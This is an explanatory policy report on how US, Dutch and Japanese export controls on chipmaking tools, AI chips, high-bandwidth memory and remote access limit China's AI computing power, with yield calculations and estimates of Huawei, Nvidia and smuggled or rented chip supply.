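# How limits on advanced chip manufacturing affect AI training, weapons and surveillance

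## The claim that fewer advanced chips mean weaker AI, weapons and surveillance

Since 2018 the United States has tried to keep China from making or buying the most advanced computer chips. It does so through export controls, which require a government licence to sell or supply listed goods, software or services abroad. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies build much of the machinery in chip factories, have adopted similar rules. Russia has faced its own restrictions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The argument for these controls is that a country that makes fewer advanced chips will have less computing power, or compute, and will therefore train weaker AI models, build fewer supercomputers and end up with less capable weapons and surveillance. Some steps in this argument have much better support than others.

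### An AI chip, by example

The H100, released in 2022, is an AI accelerator made by Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. AI accelerators are chips built for the calculations of AI models, which are mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. They do thousands of similar multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor handles a few varied tasks at a time.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H100 on a process node, or generation of chipmaking technology, in the 5-nanometre (nm) class. Nodes with smaller numbers fit more transistors into the same area, so chips can do more calculation with the same electricity. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, works at 7 nm, the node used for Nvidia's A100 from 2020. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the H100's processor and deliver data fast enough to keep it busy.

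A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, so a single chip running at that rate for a day would do about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP. US export rules define a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as its rate, in trillions of FLOP per second, multiplied by the number of bits, which is roughly 15,800 for the H100.

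Developers use such chips for training and inference. Training makes a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire explains that training needs both fast arithmetic and fast memory, while for inference the memory often matters more.

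Analysts often convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak arithmetic rate. The H20, a chip Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, has less than a sixth of the H100's rate, so a million H20s equal fewer than 170,000 H100-equivalents. The unit is convenient but somewhat misleading, because it understates the value of the H20, which has fast memory and does well at inference. It also makes the Ascend 910C, a chip from the Chinese company Huawei, look better than it is. On paper the 910C has about 80 percent of the H100's processing performance, but McGuire cites an estimate by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that it delivers about 60 percent in practice.

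### The chain of claims

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which writes the controls, argued that chipmakers need certain equipment to produce advanced chips, that supercomputers and other advanced computers need those chips, and that China can use the computers for weapons, military modernisation and human rights abuses. Each step of this argument depends on different conditions.

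The most advanced chipmaking machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes them, at over $100 million each, and China has never received one. Withholding them reduces China's output of advanced chips if Chinese engineers cannot get the same result from older machines at a bearable cost, if Chinese toolmakers do not catch up soon, and if the Dutch and Japanese governments keep restricting sales along with Washington. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that with EUV machines from 2019 on, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. Because the sale was blocked, that estimate cannot be verified.

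Limiting a country's chip manufacturing may not reduce its compute by much, because the country can also get chips made elsewhere. AI Frontiers cites an official US estimate that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. In 2024, China reportedly imported about a million slowed-down Nvidia chips legally, and until that year a shell company was illegally obtaining chips for Huawei from TSMC, more than two million in all. If domestic factories supplied a fifth of a country's new compute, halving their output would lower the total by only a tenth. A limit on manufacturing has a large effect only when other rules also block imports, smuggling and rental, or when the country needs more compute than those channels can supply.

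From compute to capability there are really four claims, one for each use:

- For AI models, performance has to keep rising with compute, and cleverer methods must not make up for a shortage. McGuire puts the growth in compute for a leading training run at 4.2 times a year since 2018. If that continued, a country whose compute stood still would fall short by a factor of about 18 after two years. Better algorithms pull the other way, since they lower the compute that any given level of performance requires.
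- For supercomputers, the simulations that matter must need more arithmetic than a country can assemble from large numbers of older chips.
- For weapons, either the design work must depend on very large computations or the weapon itself must carry a chip that the country can neither make nor buy. A missile that runs on an older type of chip, which China produces in bulk, would escape the limit altogether.
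- For surveillance, recognising faces or sifting messages must take more advanced compute than a police force can get hold of.

"Weaker" is ambiguous too. It can mean weaker than the American equivalent, or weaker than what China would have had without the limits. Chinese AI could improve every year and still be weaker in both senses.

### The purposes of the October 2022 rule

The broadest official statement of the argument is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (7 October 2022). This rule placed export controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools for the whole of China, and in it the bureau gives three groups of reasons.

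One concern is military modernisation. The bureau states that China is using advanced computing to "improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics", and for autonomous systems in radar, jamming, electronic warfare and signals intelligence. Another is weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, because advanced computers improve the calculations used to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The last is human rights. The bureau describes AI surveillance tools that China uses "without regard for basic human rights to monitor, track, and surveil citizens".

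The bureau justified applying the limits to civilian companies by citing military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of moving technology between civilian firms and the armed forces. Several older US restrictions applied only when a supplier knew that a product or service was going to a forbidden use. The bureau argued that fusion had made this too hard to know, so it based the new limits on what a chip or factory can do and where it is. The rule also tightened the terms for 28 organisations already on the Entity List, the US list of organisations that may not receive controlled American goods without a licence. The 28 included seven national supercomputing centres and surveillance companies such as Dahua and Megvii.

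In its reasons, the bureau names uses for the chips but doesn't estimate how much compute a warhead simulation or a city's camera network needs, or how much worse either would get with less. These estimates matter because under a country-wide limit the government can still give scarce chips to the army and the police first, and civilian companies might then absorb most of the shortage.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes the controls as meant both to slow China's military and intelligence capabilities and to preserve the American lead in chips and AI generally. AI Frontiers traces the 2022 rule to officials' interest in scaling laws, the observation that larger training runs produce more capable models. The two aims call for different tests, because a policy could preserve a commercial lead in AI while doing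 little to slow a weapons programme with modest computing needs.

### Making, importing and renting

Arguments about "chip controls" tend to run together three limits that work at different points.

Limits on making chips cover tools, spare parts, design software and know-how. Under the October 2022 rule, even American engineers need a licence to help a Chinese factory produce advanced chips. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted more tools, saying it aimed to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a finished product that Chinese companies import. An accelerator is of little use without HBM, so this restriction also limits how many accelerators they can complete.

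Import limits apply to finished chips and can be tightened or loosened quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) ended the presumption that the United States would refuse licences for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The change covers the H200, which has the same arithmetic rate as the H100 but faster memory. The Congressional Research Service describes a parallel approval process through which Beijing decides which companies may buy which foreign chips.

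Renting means using chips in somebody else's data centre over the internet, often in a third country, so only data crosses the Chinese border. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. But renting the same chips from a foreign owner remained largely unrestricted for three more years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client note, describes the rule requiring licences from 19 November 2026 for chips bound for data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies.

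Confusing the three leads to bad inferences. A strong Chinese model trained on rented Nvidia chips shows a gap in the limits on renting, but it doesn't show that Chinese factories can make such chips. Similarly, a record year for Chinese chipmakers doesn't show that import limits have failed.

### Chronology

The Congressional Research Service dates the present effort to 2018, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rule describes listings of supercomputing organisations that began in 2015.

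| Date | Step | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | The US adds four Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List over suspected nuclear-weapons work; one had used American processors in the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. | Importing |
| 2018–2019 | The US presses the Netherlands, which blocks the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC. | Making |
| 2019 | The US adds Huawei to the Entity List. | Making and importing |
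| 2020 | The US extends its licence rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology. TSMC stops producing Huawei's AI chip. | Importing |
| April 2021 | The US lists seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations, including the chip designer Phytium. | Making and importing |
| October 2022 | The US controls AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking tools for all of China. | Making and importing |
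| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands require licences for more types of chipmaking equipment. | Making |
| Late 2023 | The US covers the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips that Nvidia had designed for China. | Importing |
| December 2024 | The US adds further tools and HBM, and lists 140 more Chinese and China-linked organisations. | Making |
| January 2025 | The US issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. A new administration announces in May that it will not enforce it. | Importing and renting |
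| April–August 2025 | The US requires a licence for the H20, refuses it, then allows sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. | Importing |
| January 2026 | The US moves H200-class chips to case-by-case review. | Importing (loosened) |
| November 2026 | The US restricts remote access through foreign data centres and formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule. | Renting |

### Who disputes which step

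Supporters of the controls say they preserve a decisive American lead. McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so the American advantage rests on compute alone. He estimates that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's at the end of 2025 and will be seventeen times as powerful in 2027. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2026, adds that Huawei's newest chip still trails the four-year-old H100. These are comparisons of hardware, and inferring a lead in AI capability from them assumes that scale will continue to determine which models are best. Supporters do not think the controls have to work perfectly. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, sets the standard at "delay and degrade".

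Critics who stress efficiency mostly accept that Chinese companies have less compute, but argue that this matters less than Washington believes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concedes that the evidence points to a real constraint. It argues that better algorithms and model designs now produce gains that once required more hardware, and its main example is DeepSeek's cheap and capable models. It adds that smuggling undermines enforcement, and that the spread of AI through an economy may matter more than having the best model. AI Frontiers takes a middle position, arguing that as of July 2025, limits on chipmaking tools had badly slowed Chinese chipmaking, while limits on chips had little effect on the quality of Chinese models and perhaps a greater effect on the ability to serve them to many users.

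Another objection is about cost. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) supports denying advanced AI technology to the Chinese military but calls the loss of the entire Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease" for American companies. This objection could be right even if fewer advanced chips do lead to weaker AI, weapons and surveillance.

The Chinese position is that the limits no longer matter much because the replacement of foreign chips is now irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. Ma (2026) argues this in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, published in the state-run *Global Times*. The article cites SMIC's record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion and quotes Xiang Ligang, the head of a Beijing technology institute, who considers the gap with the international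 frontier "no longer wide". SMIC's results only weakly support that position, because the AI-related products it credited for the better-than-expected quarter were power-management, speciality memory and controller chips, not accelerators.

Defenders of the controls reply that the drive for self-sufficiency came first. FDD points out that Beijing has funded it since 2014. The controls therefore did not start the drive, but they could have sped it up, and CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* maintains that they did. That article cites a projection by the market-research firm TrendForce that domestic products will take half of China's AI chip market in 2026. A larger domestic share does not necessarily mean more compute, though. If imports fall faster than home production grows, the domestic share rises while the country gets less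 compute than before, so China could permanently replace foreign chips and still face a real shortage.

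## How chipmaking limits cap the supply of computing power

An AI chip begins as a blank silicon disc, or wafer, 300 mm across. Over several months, a factory builds dozens of patterned layers on the wafer and then cuts it into rectangular dies. A packaging plant mounts the working dies next to stacks of memory to make an accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. Chinese companies can carry out all of these steps, but export controls have made several steps slower, more wasteful or smaller in scale, and the losses multiply from one step to the next.

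### Printing fine features without EUV

Lithography machines shine light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and the factory then etches the pattern into the wafer. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. A standard formula in optics, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the limit:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so the smallest half-pitch they can print in one exposure is about 36 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which lowers the limit to about 10 nm even with a smaller aperture of 0.33. The tightest wires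 on a 7 nm-class chip have a half-pitch of around 20 nm (the "7 nm" doesn't measure anything on the chip), so a single EUV exposure can print them but a single DUV exposure can't.

SMIC gets around this with multipatterning, which prints a single layer in several exposures. In the simplest version, the factory divides the lines between two masks and prints the second set in the gaps between the first. In another version, it coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two narrow lines in its place. Repeating the process gives four lines. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describe ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine that China can still import, as "perfectly capable of 7nm-class logic". They think it could probably print finer features if somebody subsidised the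 slower production and lower yield.

The lack of EUV doesn't set a fixed minimum for feature size. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) reports on a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC makes on its N+3 process. In places, its wires are closer together than those on a chip made with Intel's advanced 18A process.

Multipatterning slows production and causes more defects. A layer that needs three exposures occupies the lithography machine about three times as long, so the same machines finish fewer wafers. Each exposure also requires more coating, etching and cleaning, any of which can leave a flaw, and the successive patterns have to line up to within a few nanometres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI and its computing power, expects that SMIC could keep shrinking its features with DUV, but with lower throughput, higher costs and more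 that can go wrong.

Tightly spaced wires in parts of a chip don't make the whole chip dense. Epoch AI puts SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process behind Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI chips. At half the density, a design that fills a 400 mm² die at TSMC would need about 800 mm² at SMIC, close to the roughly 850 mm² limit for a die printed in one piece. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, found that SMIC had continued to increase density but that the Kirin remained well behind its foreign peers in efficiency.

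SMIC also takes longer than TSMC to make chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months from starting a wafer to a finished, packaged Ascend. TSMC needs about three on similar nodes. The longer production time does not reduce monthly output at a factory running at a steady rate, but it does at one that is growing. If the number of wafers started doubles every year, five extra months mean about 25 percent fewer finished chips in any given month. Engineers also wait longer to learn from finished chips whether a change in the process worked.

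### Yield and die size

Yield is the share of dies that work. Specks of dust and printing errors land more or less at random across the wafer, so a large die is more likely to catch one. If fatal defects have an average density D, the chance that a die of area A has none is

yield = exp(−A × D)

Suppose D is 0.2 defects per square centimetre, an illustrative figure and not a measurement of SMIC's process. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies, which do the arithmetic, of about 665 mm² each. A wafer has room for about 80 complete dies of this size, and 26 percent of them would work, leaving about 21 good dies. The Ascend 950, in mass production since early 2026, has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each. A wafer has room for about 143 of these, and 45 percent would work, leaving about 64 good dies.

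| Defects per cm² | Good 400 mm² dies per wafer | Good 665 mm² dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96 (67% yield) | 41 (51% yield) |
| 0.2 | 64 (45% yield) | 21 (26% yield) |
| 0.5 | 19 (14% yield) | 3 (4% yield) |

Designers gain more from small dies when the manufacturing process is worse. Epoch AI thinks this probably explains the Ascend 950's switch to smaller dies. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's logic dies, while Huawei depends much more on SMIC for the 950.

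Huawei's Ascend 950 is slower than its 910C, but its smaller die improves yield and roughly doubles the compute from each wafer. On paper, the 950 has about half of an H100's arithmetic rate, compared with 80 percent for the 910C. At 0.2 defects per cm², a wafer gives enough dies for 32 Ascend 950s, or about 16 H100-equivalents, but only enough for ten or eleven 910Cs, or about 8 H100-equivalents.

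SMIC's lower transistor density sharply reduces its output, because the same design needs a larger die. At half the density, a 400 mm² design grows to 800 mm². By the same formula and at the same defect density, that cuts the yield from 45 to 20 percent and the good dies per wafer from 64 to 13, a loss of about four-fifths. Real losses can be smaller because designers make some flawed dies usable by switching off the damaged part.

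Defects ruin a much smaller share of phone processors than of AI chips because phone dies are smaller. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of 137 mm² phone dies are assumed to be usable, which implies about 0.26 defects per cm². On the same line, only 12 percent of 800 mm² AI dies would be usable. According to Patel and colleagues, as of 2025 SMIC gave only a small part of its advanced capacity to the Ascend AI chip because phone processors made better business sense.

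### Memory and packaging

Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by thinning dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, running copper connections vertically through them and stacking eight or more. An interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of very fine wires, connects the stacks to the logic dies. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of data.

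Three companies supply nearly all of the world's HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Since the American restrictions of December 2024, China has had to rely on what it makes, stockpiled or smuggled. Patel and colleagues estimate that China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, had a capacity of about 250,000 wafers a month in 2025. But it hadn't yet installed the equipment to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Older machines can replace the restricted ones for bonding the stacks, though they run more slowly and add a little to the cost, and Japanese suppliers could still sell CXMT equipment for the vertical connections. Even with this equipment, CXMT would need time to convert the lines and raise yields. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.

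That forecast may have been generous. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese manufacturer was producing HBM in volume as late as November 2026. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. Epoch AI places Chinese HBM two generations behind the best.

Packaging is the part of chipmaking that the controls restrict least. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades, and Epoch AI counts packaging among China's strengths. Large packages still waste parts, because one bad connection can ruin all the good components in a package. If a chip has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and each attaches correctly 98 percent of the time, only 82 percent of the finished packages work. In its estimates of earlier Ascend production, Epoch AI assumes that 80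 percent of packages succeed.

### The lower of two ceilings

A chip needs both logic and memory, so whichever is scarcer sets the output. Chips per year are the smaller of

- wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip
- HBM stacks × yield ÷ stacks per chip

and compute = chips × performance per chip.

Suppose SMIC gives the Ascend 950 10,000 wafers a month, a sixth of the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues expected from its advanced lines in 2026. At 64 good dies per wafer and two per chip, that is enough logic for 3.8 million chips a year. Suppose also that Huawei gets two million HBM stacks, that 80 percent survive packaging and that each chip takes four. That is enough memory for only 400,000 chips. The remaining logic dies would sit in storage, so more wafers would not raise output. Doubling the supply of stacks would double it.

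In this example, EUV machines would also leave the number of chips unchanged, but they would raise each chip's performance because a denser logic die does more arithmetic with the same memory. Limits on lithography can therefore keep reducing a country's computing power even when memory is the scarcer part.

Huawei responded to the memory shortage by selling the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950DT's memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, and the 950PR's delivers 1.6. Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph and the chip's specifications that the 950PR's memory is probably close to LPDDR, the type found in phones. CXMT makes LPDDR in quantity, so the limit on HBM supply doesn't apply to the 950PR.

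Huawei aims the 950PR at prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each byte it loads. Slow memory holds back decoding, the stage in which the model writes its answer, because the chip has to load the model's parameters again for every few characters. In 2025 Patel and colleagues called LPDDR memory unsuitable for leading language models and for large-scale inference. Huawei has partly got around that objection by using the slower chip for only one stage of inference.

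### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips, equal to 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the performance, so its total computing power is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's total would be only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

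Epoch AI derived these numbers from Huawei's memory supply. It listed the channels through which Huawei gets memory, estimated how much each supplies and matched that memory to a chip that can use it. For Chinese HBM, it started from SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was putting 5,000 wafers a month into HBM at the end of 2025 and would be putting in 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. It assumed that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's output and everything from XMC, a smaller producer.

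| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |

The unit figures are Epoch AI's median estimates. The last column multiplies them by 0.8 for the 910C and about 0.5 for the 950. Chips with foreign memory account for more than 40 percent of the total compute in that column. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times as large as Huawei's.

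Some of these inputs are much firmer than others. Half of the units are 950PRs, for which Epoch AI used a production target reported in the press. It notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, but this is weak confirmation because both figures come from Huawei's own plans. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. It also assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast capacity only at the end of each year and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Together these two assumptions cut the estimated number of chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

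If Downing is right that no Chinese company had reached volume production by late November, the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks too high. Removing those chips would lower Huawei's total by about a seventh, which would barely affect the 25-fold gap.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

H100-equivalents don't measure memory speed, so the 950PR and the 950DT count the same, although the 950DT's memory is two and a half times as fast. If each step of an answer requires reading 40 gigabytes of parameters, the 950PR, at 1.6 terabytes a second, can take at most 40 steps a second, and the 950DT, at 4 terabytes a second, can take at most 100, however fast their arithmetic is. A chip serving many users at once can share each reading among them, but the chip with faster memory keeps an advantage.

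Huawei looks less far behind in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed. Its 950DT has half the H100's arithmetic rate but comparable memory bandwidth. Epoch AI finds that, counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, Nvidia's lead in 2026 is nearly 200 times in arithmetic but 71 times in bandwidth. It also suggests that the 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth per dollar, though this relies on an assumed price of about $20,000 for the Huawei chip.

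Epoch AI thinks, however, that Huawei's real output is probably lower than its H100-equivalents suggest, because Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Two chips with equal ratings may do very different amounts of work depending on their software. Epoch AI cites a test by SemiAnalysis in which the same Nvidia hardware produced 1,920 tokens, or fragments of text, per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another.

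The comparison also depends on the number format. Tom's Hardware places Huawei's 950PR between the H100 and the H200, while Epoch AI rates it at half an H100. At 4-bit precision the 950PR does 2,000 trillion operations a second, about what the H100 does at 8-bit precision, and the H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the two chips look about equal when each is measured at its fastest format. Epoch AI compares both at 8 bits, which is fairer for work that needs that precision, but a company whose models run well at 4 bits gets more out of the 950PR than Epoch AI's figure implies.

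### Memory or wafers

Analysts disagree about whether chip fabrication or high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits China's AI chip production more. Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that SMIC was no longer the bottleneck, because a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity would soon be enough for more than a million Ascend dies. They estimated that Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, but about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. They also cited trade talks in which Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax the limits on HBM but didn't ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

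Epoch AI agrees, and calculates the nearly 200-fold gap by multiplying two differences. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei in 2026, and its chips pair each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much compute. But Epoch AI's model assumes that HBM is the limit. It says its figures for China's domestic output are upper bounds if wafers or packaging run out first.

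The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES has drawn attention to wafers instead. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity as a more immediate constraint than design capability, though this leaves open whether memory is scarcer still. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices. That figure covers all of SMIC's production, including the mature nodes that make up most of its business, so it doesn't show how full the 7 nm lines are.

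Estimates for those lines differ widely. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. Tom's Hardware describes a plan to raise 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold within two years to 100,000 a month, which implies a starting point of only 20,000. It also gives a range of 50,000 to 60,000 for 2026, but that includes all production at 22 nm and below.

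The number of wafers Huawei needs for its AI chips depends heavily on yield. Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s of both versions, which need 2.14 million good dies. By a rough calculation, making those dies takes about 2,800 wafers a month at 0.2 defects per cm² and about 9,200 at 0.5, before any losses in packaging. The higher figure is about 15% of capacity if capacity is 60,000 wafers a month, but nearly half if it is 20,000. In that case, the rest would have to cover Huawei's phone processors and the chips of about fourteen other designers.

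Memory is therefore the more likely limit for chips that need HBM, unless SMIC's yields are much worse or its capacity much smaller than SemiAnalysis believes. Wafers matter more for the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM. Both can be scarce at once, and buyers can't get all the chips they want. Tom's Hardware reports that prices for the 950PR rose by about 20 percent after DeepSeek released a model adapted to Huawei's chips. The older 910C had sold out in China by August 2026, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). The dispute matters for policy because a ban on HBM sales limits memory, while a ban on lithography machines limits wafer production. Tightening the limit that isn't binding has little effect until the other one rises.

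### Shortages outside China

American chip designers also face manufacturing limits, even though they can buy from the best factories. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, and a similar share of CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting logic and memory on an interposer. They used only about 12 percent of the most advanced logic dies. Like Huawei, they were short of memory, but they were also short of packaging.

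During 2026 the pressure spread to wafers, as most of the leading AI chips moved to TSMC's 3 nm process at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI would take just under 60 percent of that process's output in 2026 and that the lines would run above their nominal capacity in the second half of the year. TSMC couldn't install more machines until it had built cleanrooms for them. In June its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand had outstripped supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). The company has since decided to build another 3 nm plant in Taiwan, but production there won't begin until the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of TSMC's third-quarter results call.

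Packaging capacity has grown quickly but remains scarce. TrendForce estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, up from the 65,000 to 75,000 that Epoch AI uses for the end of 2025. Chiam and colleagues thought this constraint was easing, but in July Wei still described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found that CoWoS capacity was in short supply in September, along with 3 nm and 2 nm wafers.

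The memory shortage may last longest. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK Hynix, which supplies Nvidia, warns it could continue through 2030. In the third quarter of 2026 the company made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of almost 80 percent. Other forecasts are less gloomy. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites industry expectations of shortages through at least 2027, and in *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, CSIS doubts that SK Hynix's new plants will bring relief before late that year. Even Nvidia, which Epoch AI estimates takes about half of the world's HBM, plans to put less memory in its next flagship chip than it had intended.

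The limit on computing power is still far higher for American companies than for Chinese ones, and American companies can raise it by paying for new factories and waiting for them to open. Chinese companies also have the money and are building factories, but they can't buy some of the machines that would make those factories as productive. The worldwide shortage also lowers what the ban on HBM sales costs the countries that enforce it, because memory makers lose little by not selling to China when they can sell everything they produce to other customers.

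## Imported, smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies also import, smuggle and rent chips, so a ceiling on domestic manufacturing limits only part of their compute. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, estimated that the AI chips available to them through all channels were equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s. This total has built up since 2020, so it isn't directly comparable with Huawei's and Nvidia's yearly production.

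| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales data from public companies |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | An older estimate for 2024, a simulation for 2025 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and Epoch AI's data on Huawei |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | A simulation built on known data centres |
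| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Chips from Chinese companies make up slightly less than a third of the total, so halving them would have lowered it by only 16 percent.

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. This would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the 90 percent range should be narrower. But ChinaTalk claims confidence in the total only to within an order of magnitude, and the count doesn't account for chips that have burnt out.

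Two checks partly support the total. A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also came to roughly 2.8 million. Both estimates are so uncertain that the close match is probably partly luck. The other check, which covers only chips inside China, comes from a reader's comment on the first article. The reader cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 × 10^21 FLOP per second at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with 1.8 million for ChinaTalk's three channels inside China.

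### Chips sold with American approval

Legal imports are the best-documented channel because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Most of these imports were chips that Nvidia designed to fit just under the American limits of the time.

| Nvidia chip | When Chinese companies could buy it | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
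| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, sold chips worth another 22,000 H100-equivalents.

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia slowed only the links in the A800 and H800, so for about a year Chinese companies could legally buy chips that were barely worse than the restricted ones. In October 2023 the US set a much stricter limit on arithmetic speed, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

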